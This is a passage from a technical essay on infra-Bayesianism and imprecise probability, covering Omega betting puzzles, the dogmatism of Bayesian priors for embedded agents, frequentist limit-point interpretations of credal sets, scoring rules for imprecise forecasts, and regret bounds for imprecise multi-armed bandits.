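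Gelb recognizes that Bob can escape by giving up his causal assumption, but says that Bob would then be assuming an odd causal structure. This seems too harsh, because Bob only has to believe that the way he is disposed to bet affects which question Omega asks, as it does in the story. He does not have to believe that his bet changes the answer to a question.

Kosoy's answer is that reinforcement learning has no direct way to express this. She gave it to Filan, the host of AXRP, when discussing a similar puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A standard reinforcement learning hypothesis specifies what the agent will observe after each sequence of actions and observations. Since Omega asks the question before Bob bets, the hypothesis cannot make the question depend on the bet. Bob could, however, use a hypothesis on which he is wrong three times in four whichever way he bets. This misdescribes how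 the answers come about but correctly predicts his winnings. If he initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 1%, and gives 99% to being wrong half the time, then 15 wrong bets and 5 right ones are enough to make him stop, by which point he has lost $9.50.

Randomizing would help both of them. If Bob tosses a fair coin that Omega cannot predict and bets accordingly, he is right half the time whatever Omega asks, and averages $0.05. But he has no reason to toss it under his prior, because under a single distribution a coin flip between two bets is never worth more than the better bet. If every distribution in Ingrid's set makes the coin independent of the answers and of Omega's choice, tossing it has a lower expectation of 0.05, so she prefers it to refusing. If Omega might predict the coin, the lower expectation falls back to −0.475 and she refuses.

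### Better beliefs or better payoffs

Ingrid avoids Bob's losses because of her decision rule as well as her credal set. Bob could have had any distribution in that set, so under each one some bet is worth at least $0.05. Refusing is therefore never best, and E-admissibility requires her to bet. Maximality permits her to refuse, provided that she has no private coin, because no single plan beats refusing under every distribution. Only the maximin rule requires her to refuse.

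Ingrid's beliefs are still better than Bob's in one respect, which is that they don't rule out the truth. When Bob bets yes, he assigns yes a probability of at least 1/2, but the actual frequency is 1/4. Ingrid's set contains the distribution that describes what Omega would do if she bet the same way.

Ingrid has also learned nothing about Omega's intentions. Suppose Omega were friendly and, whenever possible, asked a question she would get right. Betting would then earn her 3/4 × 1.10 − 1/4 = $0.575 a round, but with the same set she would still refuse. A defender can say that a full infra-Bayesian agent would also give some weight to other hypotheses, such as that she wins at least 70% of her bets, and would discover the friendly Omega by trying a few bets. That is a good reply, but Bob can discover the hostile Omega in a similar way. Ingrid's advantage is that she was safe without having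 thought of a hostile predictor, because she only had to avoid assuming anything about how Omega chooses.

### The charge of dogmatism

Gelb uses the bet to illustrate a general claim about knowledge. A precise Bayesian who is learning about an environment starts with a prior over hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if the prior gives the true hypothesis any weight, the agent's predictions will converge to the correct ones. This holds only for the course of action the agent follows, and the agent may remain wrong about what would have happened had it acted otherwise. The theorem does not guarantee convergence if the prior gives the true hypothesis no weight.

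Kosoy argues that a real agent always gives no weight to the true hypothesis. An agent has to do calculations with its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and usually other things at least as complicated, so no hypothesis the agent can use describes the world exactly. Yet the probabilities of its hypotheses add up to 1, which leaves no probability for the possibility that all of them are false. Kosoy told Filan that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." Conditioning cannot correct this belief, because it never raises a probability from zero.

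When Filan asked why an agent could not have a perfect model of itself, Kosoy cited the difference in complexity and also said that an agent told what it is about to do might do the opposite, so no prediction it can consult is guaranteed to be right. The second reason is stronger. A program can contain a complete description of its own code, so a self-model does not have to be bigger than the thing it describes. But such a description does not stop an agent from consulting a prediction of its next action and then defying it. Gelb applies the point to opponents, arguing that if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob.

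Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without mentioning embedded agents. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* holds that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory, and cites Hilary Putnam among others. A construction of the kind Putnam used shows why. Take any prior that a program can calculate, and let $M(1 \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1})$ be the probability it gives to the next bit being 1. Now define a sequence by

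$$x_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(1 \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1}) \le \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The prior never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2, no matter how many earlier bits it has been updated on, even though a program could produce every bit. Its predictions fail on this sequence in the same way that Bob's bets fail against Omega.

Filan objected that a Bayesian could average over all the distributions in a credal set. Kosoy replied that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about everything. Under the hypothesis that every second bit is 0, for example, the other bits could encode which computer programs eventually halt, which no program can work out in general. Any average the agent can calculate has to assign probabilities to those bits, and if the bits are uncomputable, it gives the true sequence no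 weight as a hypothesis. The agent can use the set without calculating every distribution in it. For example, if its payoff depends only on the bits known to be 0, the lower expectation is easy to find.

An infra-Bayesian agent's prior over sets also gives probability one to the claim that at least one of its hypotheses is true. But the agent can ensure that this claim is true by including the hypothesis that anything may happen. A precise Bayesian might likewise reserve some probability for "none of the above", but that hypothesis assigns no probabilities to observations, so she cannot use it in updating. Representing such a hypothesis as a set at least lets it affect the agent's choices, through its worst case. However, a hypothesis that excludes nothing guarantees the agent no more than it could get in complete ignorance. For a better guarantee, the agent needs hypotheses that rule something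 out and so might be false.

But a false prior is not always harmful. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) discusses Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that gives every computable sequence some weight, and more weight to those that shorter programs can generate. Suppose, as in Kosoy's example, that every second bit is 0 and the rest form an uncomputable sequence, so that the true sequence is not among the method's hypotheses. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that the method's probability for 0 in the predictable positions still approaches 1, so this "dogmatic" prior learns the regularity.

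The theorem covers only prediction, not action, and it concerns Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. Nobody knows whether it still holds if the predictable bits are 0 only with some fixed probability. Matolcsi also thinks a general theory of learning should make it obvious that an agent can learn such a simple rule, without needing a hard theorem. His complaint is fair, but it concerns what is easy to prove. The dogmatism argument shows that the usual guarantee does not apply to real agents, but not that their beliefs will lead to bad results.

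### Whether learning requires exact simulation

A commenter on Gelb's post accepted that a learner cannot simulate something more complex than itself, but doubted that it always needs to. Suppose a learner must work out which of two rules is being used to label networks of points and lines with numbers. The first rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no connections among them. No known algorithm calculates either number efficiently for large networks. But the learner can tell the rules apart with one query by submitting a network of n points that are all connected to each other. The first rule gives n and the second gives 1. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole collection of hypotheses, not on how hard each is to compute.

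The reply under the post conceded the point but called it mostly immaterial. Outside contrived examples, people rarely find a collection of hypotheses that is feasible to learn but has some that are infeasible to evaluate. It is very implausible that anyone could specify a collection that is feasible to learn and includes an exact description of the universe. We build learning algorithms because we don't know most of what we want them to learn, so their hypotheses have to be broad and mostly uninformative.

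This seems right, though it replaces a claim of impossibility with one of implausibility. The commenter's learner also gains less than it might appear, because it can know which rule is correct and still be unable to predict the label of the next large network. But the example shows that a hypothesis can be useful to an agent that cannot calculate all its consequences. Infra-Bayesianism relies on the same fact when it uses a set containing uncomputable sequences.

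### How detailed the hypotheses have to be

Matolcsi, who studied the theory for three months with Kosoy as his mentor, doubts that an agent can get by with a few simple hypotheses, even if a set can leave most of the world undescribed. The theory guarantees, roughly, that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually do about as well as it would in the worst case that hypothesis allows. An agent can meet this guarantee and still behave foolishly when conditions are better than the worst case.

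Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and has no model of anything else. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as it would expect if Murphy controlled everything outside its model. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. For the agent, the sunshine and the coin together outweigh a burned hand, so Murphy would not have allowed both just to trick it. None of the agent's hypotheses explains its luck, and the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

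His technical version uses square-free numbers, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free. Suppose that in each round the agent sees either a good signal, which adds no loss, or a bad one, which adds a loss of 3. It also chooses between a sensible action, which adds no loss, and a foolish one, which adds a loss of 1. (These values are only for illustration.) Its policy is flawed because it acts foolishly for as long as the bad signals come in exactly the square-free rounds.

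If the agent's only hypothesis is that anything may happen, the flaw does not count against the policy. Murphy can make the agent lose 3 a round by always sending bad signals, but only 0.61 × 3 + 1, or about 2.8, by exploiting the flaw. The worst case is therefore the same as for an agent that always acts sensibly. But if the actual signals follow the square-free pattern, the agent acts foolishly forever.

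Now the agent also has the hypothesis that the signal is good in every round whose number is divisible by 4 or 9. Under this hypothesis, Murphy can send bad signals in at most two thirds of the rounds, so a sensible agent loses at most 2 a round on average. The flawed agent still loses about 2.8 a round when Murphy exploits its flaw. Its policy therefore does noticeably worse than it could under one of the agent's hypotheses, and the guarantee rules it out. The new hypothesis describes only part of the pattern. Matolcsi counts the ability to use such partial hypotheses as a real improvement on the classical theory, in which a hypothesis has to give probabilities for every signal.

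He still concludes that an agent would probably need a very broad collection of very detailed hypotheses, so that one of them always accounts for nearly all its good fortune. A hypothesis that limits the agent's average loss from everything unrelated to the stove would be a simple fix, but the average has to be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of it finding out whether the hypothesis is true.

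Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring. People who played with chemicals may once have looked foolish too, but their experiments led to chemistry. She also considers it natural to assume that some prior is both rich enough and practical to compute with. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost qualifies, and the success of deep learning across many fields suggests to her that there is a mathematical reason why simple algorithms can learn so much. Agents might also represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to, which would let them consider many more.

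Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring. It had burned its hand many times, and the guarantee should still protect it when the weather changes. Kosoy agreed that the guarantee doesn't forbid touching the stove, but said a natural algorithm would not do it unless some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. This is probably true, but it assumes the algorithm is sensible in a way the theorem does not require. Matolcsi's classical examples have the same weakness, since they involve policies that satisfy a guarantee but that nobody would deliberately build.

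She then looked for a stricter requirement that would rule out such behaviour. She withdrew her first proposal and guessed that another might work if the agent could randomize in a way that is "dogmatically unobservable by Murphy". Like Ingrid's private coin, this requires the agent to assume, perhaps without justification, that nothing in the world can predict its random choices. Kosoy noted that the assumption would also leave the theory unable to handle many problems involving predictors. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be certain that doing so will not bring some benefit.

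## A sequence whose frequencies never settle, and what fixes the set

Omega beat Bob by choosing which question to ask, but a prior can also fail without an adversary. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The learner assumes that the tosses are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that every bias is initially equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives her a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) for heads on the next toss.

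| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Share of heads | Laplace's probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 64 heads |

Every run of tails brings the share of heads down to exactly 1/3, and every run of heads brings it back to just above 2/3. Laplace's rule gives its most extreme probabilities at the end of a run, when it assigns about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing for a whole run. It then gives the wrong outcome the higher probability for about the first third of the next run, and this period gets longer each time because the runs do.

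This is a problem for one prior rather than for precise Bayesianism in general. A Bayesian who gives some weight to the hypothesis "each run is twice as long as the last" will soon predict the sequence almost perfectly. An interval from 1/3 to 2/3 seems to describe the coin better than any single number in it, but it doesn't help predict the next toss. Someone who bets that each toss will repeat the one before loses only once per run.

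### Frequencies without a limit

Frequentists define the probability of an event as the limit of its relative frequency in an infinite sequence of trials, but the share of heads here has no limit. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) uses the set of all its limit points instead. A limit point is a value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however long the sequence goes on. The nth toss moves the share by at most 1/n, so the steps shrink towards zero. As the share keeps rising and falling, it therefore comes arbitrarily close to every value in between, and the limit points are all the numbers from 1/3 to 2/3. On this reading, the set describes the sequence, not anyone's opinions.

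The lower expectation then has a concrete meaning. Suppose someone buys a ticket on every toss that pays 10 on heads. Her average payoff keeps moving between about 3.33, which is the ticket's lower expectation, and 6.67. If she pays 3 a ticket, she will eventually stay ahead, but if she pays 4, she will keep falling behind however long she plays. She can care about the lower figure without being pessimistic, because the average keeps returning to it, but only if she is playing for the long run and minds the low points more than she enjoys the high ones.

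Fröhlich and colleagues also prove a converse. For any credal set over finitely many outcomes, there is a sequence whose limit points give each option the same lower expectation as the credal set does. So anyone who uses a credal set chooses as if she had such a sequence in mind. The limit points need not form a convex set. With three outcomes, the frequencies can circle a closed curve forever without entering the region inside it. Filling in that region changes no lower expectation, so Fröhlich and colleagues treat the curve and the filled region as equivalent for repeated bets.

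This reading also favours updating by conditioning every distribution in the set separately. To find the frequency of heads given some event, one counts only the trials in which the event occurred, and this gives the same result if the event's lower probability is above 0. The agent who abandoned her plan after seeing White's coin was following this rule. The extra number in an a-measure, which records value obtained elsewhere, doesn't correspond to any frequency.

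The idea goes back to Walley and Fine's *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (1982). Its motivation is partly empirical. Fröhlich and colleagues cite experiments collected by Igor Gorban in which relative frequencies kept fluctuating over very long periods of observation. Fierens and Fine's *Towards a Chaotic Probability Model for Frequentist Probability* (2003) uses the same mathematics as theories of imprecise belief to model stable physical sources of highly irregular data. Their earlier *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures* (2001) holds that the whole set is the description and that no single distribution in it is the true one.

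### Which frequencies count

Frequentists do not all derive the set from the same frequencies. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, its share of heads approaches 1/2, which is the only limit point. But the share is 1 among the odd-numbered tosses and 0 among the even-numbered ones. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, distinguish this kind of irregularity from the kind Walley and Fine studied, in which the frequency in the whole sequence fails to settle. Pablo Fierens, Leandro Rêgo and Terrence Fine studied differences between subsequences in 2009 by comparing their frequencies. They likened their method to a microscope, in which more complex rules for selecting trials act as stronger lenses and reveal more of the set's structure.

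The alternating coin therefore gets the set {0.5} on one approach and the whole interval from 0 to 1 on the other. The block sequence's interval widens from "1/3 to 2/3" to "0 to 1" if we may select the runs of heads. Without any restriction on the selections, almost every sequence would get the widest possible set, so somebody has to choose which frequencies matter, even though the frequencies themselves are objective. Richard von Mises, who founded this kind of frequentism, accepted that one has to specify the allowed selections for each problem.

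A more serious difficulty is that nobody sees an infinite sequence. After 63 tosses, the coin might start alternating forever, and then its only limit point would be 1/2. Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that no finite part of a sequence has any bearing on its limit, and say their theory needs further assumptions about randomness to connect it with data. Marco Cattaneo, who studied a model in which the chance can change from trial to trial within an interval, concluded that imprecise probabilities have no generally valid, clear empirical meaning.

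Estimating the set runs into the same difficulty. Walley and Fine's estimator, described in *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), takes the lowest relative frequency recorded since trial k, where k moves later as the data accumulate. After 63 tosses of the block sequence, starting at toss 8 gives a range of 0.333 to 0.677 for heads, which is nearly right. Starting at toss 53 gives 0.333 to 0.396. Starting at toss 8 works because it covers several runs, but choosing that starting point requires knowing something about the sequence. Fröhlich and Williamson prove a negative result about this estimator but argue that it is no reason for pessimism.

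Kosoy agreed with a reader who suggested that infra-Bayesianism is broadly compatible with frequentism. Real experiments are at best similar, never identical, so their frequencies need not converge. She said the theory arguably solves this problem by replacing the limit with the convex hull of all the limit points. However, she sees the theory more as a synthesis of frequentism and Bayesianism. It offers guarantees about long-run performance, as frequentist methods do. It also has the Bayesian features of priors, updates and the ability to identify the best policy even for a prior too broad to learn from.

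Limit points do not translate directly into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which is a closed set of distributions over whole sequences of observations. Here, two distributions are close if they nearly agree about a long initial stretch. "The share of heads eventually stays between 0.3 and 0.7" places no restriction on any initial stretch, so the smallest closed set that covers it contains every distribution. The agent needs a hypothesis that specifies when the bounds start to hold, such as "the share stays between 0.3 and 0.7 from the eighth toss on". This is true of the block sequence, and some finite run of tosses would refute it if it were false. It is also a different kind of claim from Fierens and Fine's, because one distribution in the set is exactly right, namely the one that makes the block sequence certain. The agent manages without knowing which distribution that is.

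### Shah's question

In a discussion under the 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, Rohin Shah and Kosoy discussed what such a set is supposed to match. Shah imagined an infinite sequence of bits. The even bits come from a fair coin, and the odd bits are chosen by another agent, which we cannot model but suspect of choosing 1 slightly more often than 0. Someone who is merely risk-averse might make a smaller bet on 1 at an odd position than an expected utility maximizer would. Someone whose uncertainty reflects what she knows might have Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits and never bet on them. Shah felt that an infradistribution ought to "reflect reality" and doubted that it could also express an arbitrary degree of risk aversion. He allowed that the two requirements might be the same once Knightian uncertainty is permitted.

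Kosoy first replied that an agent who values money linearly and has a crisp infradistribution should bet either everything or nothing. If p is the probability of a 1, her expected gain from betting on 1 at even odds is the stake times (2p − 1). In the worst case, p is the lowest probability in her set. If this lowest probability is above 1/2, a larger stake is always better. Otherwise, no stake does better than betting nothing.

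A non-crisp infradistribution can recommend a moderate bet. In Kosoy's example, an agent compares three times an option's payoff if a bit is 0 with its payoff if the bit is 1, and values the option at the smaller of the two. She has $0.50 and can bet any part of it at even odds. If she bets x dollars on 1, the two quantities are 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x. The smaller one is highest at x = 0.25, where both are 0.75, so she bets half her money.

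Shah replied that this seemed to be finding a set of a-measures that rationalizes his behaviour, when he wanted to start from the facts and see what behaviour they implied. He asked whether some aspect of reality shouldn't determine the set. He thought he and Kosoy agreed about the mathematics, and suggested that they "leave the philosophy alone for a while".

Kosoy nevertheless answered that a crisp infradistribution is the claim that the true distribution is in the set. The agent is guaranteed a certain expected utility if the claim is true, and nothing otherwise. With a non-crisp infradistribution, the guarantee varies with the true distribution. Kosoy therefore regards such an infradistribution as a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree, and says this degree has a formal definition for several classes of infradistribution.

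Her betting example shows what this means. Suppose the true probability of 1 is p, and the agent values some option at v. By her rule, the option must pay at least v/3 if the bit is 0 and at least v if it is 1. Its true expected payoff is therefore at least

$$(1-p)\,\frac{v}{3} + p\,v \;=\; \frac{1+2p}{3}\,v.$$

The guarantee is v if the bit is certain to be 1, two thirds of v if the bit is fair, and a third of v if the bit is certain to be 0. We can treat the factor (1 + 2p)/3 as the degree to which the source of the bit has the property "tends to produce 1". For a crisp set, this factor would be 1 for every distribution inside the set, and the theory would offer no guarantee for distributions outside it.

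This makes sense of non-crisp sets, but it only partly answers Shah. Nothing about the bit requires the guarantee to fall to a third rather than a half when the bit is certain to be 0. That number reflects how much the agent is willing to give up in one case to do better in another. Even for crisp sets, the true distribution doesn't determine which set to use, because any set that contains it can be enlarged and still contain it.

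Another reply in the discussion was that an infra-Bayesian agent would have more than one hypothesis about the odd bits. For example, she might give equal weight to "anything may happen at odd positions" and "each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6". A single $1 bet on 1 at even odds is worth −$1 under the first hypothesis and $0.20 under the second, or −$0.40 overall, so she refuses it. But if there are 1,000 odd bits, she can bet $1 on each and stop if she is ever $10 behind. This costs her at most $10 under the first hypothesis. Under the second it earns her about $197, allowing for a 2% chance that bad luck makes her stop early, so the policy is worth about $93 overall.

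This deals well with Shah's example, because the theory now includes the suspicion about the other agent, and the suspicion affects what she does. But it doesn't explain what determines the sets. The weights of one half are a prior, and Shah could ask what aspect of reality determines them. A precise Bayesian has no better answer about her weights, but the infra-Bayesian also has to say why the second hypothesis starts at 0.6.

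### A set for every cautious valuation

Kosoy had also told Shah that an infradistribution can be thought of as a concave way of valuing options, which seemed to her a fairly general way of adding risk aversion to decision theory. A valuation V is concave if a mixture of two options is always worth at least the corresponding average of their values. This is a numerical relative of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion. If V is also monotone, meaning that raising a payoff never lowers an option's value, then apart from some technical conditions there is a set of a-measures such that

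$$V(f) = \min_{(m,b)}\Big[\sum_\omega m(\omega) f(\omega) + b\Big], \qquad b = \max_{g}\Big[V(g) - \sum_\omega m(\omega) g(\omega)\Big].$$

This is a form of Legendre–Fenchel duality. The graph of a concave function curves downward, so at each point we can draw a flat surface that touches the graph there and lies above it everywhere else. The function's value at any point is the lowest value that these surfaces take there. Each surface has a slope m and a height b, which together form an a-measure, and the slopes are never negative because the function is monotone.

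The participant who suggested using several hypotheses concluded that all risk aversion can be interpreted as radical uncertainty about part of the environment, combined with an assumption of the worst. Shah asked whether the resulting set would be meaningful. A simple case suggests that it need not be. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is fair, but cares less about an extra dollar the more she has. She values an option by averaging the square roots of its dollar payoffs and squaring the result. An option that pays $16 on heads and $4 on tails has an expected payoff of $10, but she values it at ((4 + 2)/2)² = $9.

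Her valuation is concave and monotone, so the duality applies. As long as every payoff is positive, her valuation equals the minimum of $m_H f(H) + m_T f(T)$ over all positive weights with $1/m_H + 1/m_T = 4$. For this option, the minimizing weights are 3/8 on heads and 3/4 on tails, which give 6 + 3 = 9. The formula fits her choices perfectly, but the set of weights comes entirely from how she values money, since she isn't uncertain about the coin and doesn't expect the worst.

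We could avoid this case by insisting on crisp sets. A set is crisp if adding a sure amount to every payoff raises the option's value by that amount, and doubling every payoff doubles its value. The square-root agent fails the first condition, because adding $5 to both payoffs raises the option's value by about $5.37. But requiring crispness doesn't remove attitudes in general, since the agents with different beliefs and attitudes who bet identically on Ellsberg's urn all meet both conditions. The duality therefore strengthens Shah's worry. If almost any cautious behaviour has a set that fits it, we need evidence beyond the set's existence to conclude that it describes the world.

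### Scoring a set

One place to look is how well a set does as a forecast. A hypothesis about a long sequence can simply be false, like the claim that the share of heads in the block sequence stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from the eighth toss on, since after eight tosses it is 5/8. But a single toss cannot refute "the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7". It cannot refute "the probability is 0.5" either, and for precise forecasts the usual remedy is a score. The Brier score penalizes a forecast q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If the forecaster's own probability is p, her expected penalty for reporting q is

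$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

This is lowest exactly when q = p. A score with this property is called strictly proper. It rewards honesty and gives one way to measure how far beliefs are from the truth.

The ordinary Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to report an interval. Suppose her interval is 0.3 to 0.7, she must report a single number, and she wants to minimize her greatest expected penalty. Her best report is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if her interval were 0 to 1, or if she were a precise Bayesian with a probability of 0.5.

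*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) proves that no change to the score fully solves this, because no real-valued score for imprecise forecasts is strictly proper. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a related result. It requires an honest report to have at least as good an expected score as any other report, under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster's interval for heads is 0 to 1, her set includes certainty of heads and certainty of tails, so reporting "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other report however the coin lands. A second forecaster, whose probability is exactly 0.5, then cannot expect to do better by reporting 0.5 than by reporting "0 to 1". Her honest report must not do worse either, so the two reports must score the same. Singh and colleagues conclude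 that only a score that ignores the forecast meets the requirement.

The result is awkward for Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities and also holds that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring imprecise credences* that he cannot hold both views as they stand. Joyce would relax the demand that accuracy be a single quantity. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead relax strict immodesty, the demand that anyone with a rational state of belief regard it as more accurate than all its rivals. Jason Konek thinks the impossibility reflects something inherent in imprecision. He has proposed a family of scores that, like versions of Hurwicz's rule, differ in how much weight they give to the best and worst cases. A set can do well on one score and badly on another, so its accuracy depends partly on an attitude to uncertainty.

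Fröhlich and Williamson suggest judging forecasts relative to a model of the data. They argue that imprecise beliefs are warranted if the data really come from a set of probabilities, but that this argument doesn't apply if there is one true distribution and the set only expresses ignorance of it. This is a significant limitation, because most philosophical arguments for credal sets are about ignorance.

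Singh and colleagues try to restore the incentive for honesty by having the person who uses the forecast pay the forecaster a share of what she earns by acting on it. If she announces in advance how she will resolve the imprecision, for instance by maximin, the forecaster never gains by lying, but he can tell some lies without losing anything. So she announces only that she will choose a method at random after he reports. In the simplest case, she draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and acts on λ times the lower end of his interval plus 1 − λ times the upper end. For each λ, he is to evaluate his prospects as though his own probability were the corresponding point in his true interval. Only an honest report then makes the probability she acts on match his for every λ. Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting score is strictly proper.

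Applying the method to the Brier score shows how much depends on that way of evaluating prospects. Suppose the forecaster's interval is 0.3 to 0.7 and every λ is equally likely:

| Report | Average penalty if heads | Average penalty if tails | Penalty he expects on this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 (honest) | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.237 |
| 0.5 exactly | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

He prefers to be honest because he expects a penalty of 0.237. But averaged over the draws, his penalty will be 0.263 whether the coin lands heads or tails. His estimate is too low because he treats heads as more likely whenever the draw favours the upper end of his interval, although the draw has no connection with the coin. Reporting 0.5 would give him a lower expected penalty under every distribution in his set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's theorem leads us to expect this sort of outcome. As Singh and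 colleagues describe it, any such score must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones.

The method may still help a decision maker who wants to know how unsure her forecaster is, provided the forecaster is willing to reason in the way it requires. It cannot show that his interval describes the coin better than its midpoint does, because the midpoint does better on this score however the coin lands.

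## Bandits, regret bounds and the case for planning for the worst

An agent who uses an interval of probabilities for a coin might make better decisions than one who uses its midpoint, even if no score shows that the interval describes the coin better. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, guarantees about how well an agent will do were the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism. The simplest setting for such guarantees is a bandit problem, named after slot machines.

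In each round of a bandit problem, an agent picks one of several arms and receives a reward. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that she doesn't know. She has to try the arms to find out which is best, but each round she spends on a worse arm lowers her expected total reward. Her regret after N rounds is N times the expected reward of the best arm, minus her expected total reward. With K arms, good algorithms keep regret to roughly √(KN), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as N grows.

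Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm a credal set instead of a distribution. When the agent picks an arm, the outcome comes from some distribution in that arm's set. Which distribution it is can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened, including the arm she has just picked. A hypothesis H assigns a credal set to every arm, and the agent knows the class of possible hypotheses but not which one is true. Write $v_H(x)$ for the lower expectation of the reward from arm x. Regret is then

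$$\mathrm{Regret}_H(N) = N \max_x v_H(x) \;-\; \min_{\nu} E_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big],$$

where $r_n$ is the reward in round n and ν ranges over all the ways of choosing distributions that H allows.

This is a modest benchmark. Suppose arm 1 pays 1 with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The benchmark is 0.4 a round, so someone who always picks arm 2 has no regret, even if arm 1 would have paid 70% of the time.

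The older theory of adversarial bandits uses a stricter benchmark, the reward the agent would have earned by picking the best single arm in every round. An agent that does nearly as well as this benchmark also does nearly as well as Kosoy's, because the arm with the highest lower expectation would have earned at least Kosoy's benchmark. So the older methods are enough when there are only a few arms. Kosoy's framework is for problems with too many arms to try, where a small change of arm can also cause a large change in the reward.

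Her example is a city that chooses its traffic light settings each day. Two roads run from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they divide them between beach and cinema for unpredictable reasons, which may include the lights themselves. Average traffic on the third road is also fixed. The city can learn these two averages but not how the residents will divide their trips, so the benchmark is the setting that keeps waiting times lowest when the trips are divided in the most inconvenient way.

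### The main bound

The main theorem needs four assumptions:

- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome, such as the expected number of trips.
- The restrictions are equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too fast as the outcome changes.
- A vector of $D_Z$ numbers describes each hypothesis, and the equations are linear in these numbers as well as in the outcome.

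The regret is then at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^{2}\, D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{N} \;+\; D_Z^{2}\,C\right).$$

Here $D_W$ is the number of independent equations, R is the size of the largest hypothesis in a suitable norm, and C is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. S is explained below. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The number of arms, which may be infinite, does not appear in the bound.

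The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one whose best arm has the highest lower expectation, and pulls that arm until the average outcome is precise enough to eliminate a good part of the set. If the average outcome contradicts the chosen hypothesis, the set shrinks, which can happen only a limited number of times before little is left to learn. If the average outcome nearly satisfies the hypothesis's equations, the average reward is at least close to what the hypothesis guaranteed, because the average of a convex reward is at least the reward at the average outcome. The true hypothesis is very probably still in the set, and the algorithm chose the hypothesis with the highest guarantee, so the average reward is also at least close to what the true hypothesis guarantees.

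S measures how steeply the equations cut across the boundary of the possible outcomes. When S is small, an average outcome can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from every possible outcome that satisfies them exactly. The reward may then fall well short of the guarantee, and the bound gets worse.

An agent that follows this algorithm is an optimist about which hypothesis is true and a pessimist about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

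The second assumption is restrictive. When the agent observes only rewards, the theorem does not cover a claim such as "this arm pays out between 30% and 70% of the time", because the claim is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple problems of this kind often have poor regret bounds. She also hoped that later work would extend the framework from bandits to reinforcement learning, where an action can affect the situation the agent faces next.

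### What the guarantee asserts

For each hypothesis H in the class, let $v_H$ be the highest lower expectation of any arm under H. If the environment satisfies H, the theorem guarantees the agent an expected total over N rounds of at least $N v_H$ minus the bound. Because the bound grows like √N, the average shortfall per round goes to zero as N grows. If several hypotheses are true, the one with the highest $v_H$ gives the strongest guarantee, and if none is true, the agent has no guarantee. The theorem guarantees no more than this even when the environment is more favorable than the true hypotheses require.

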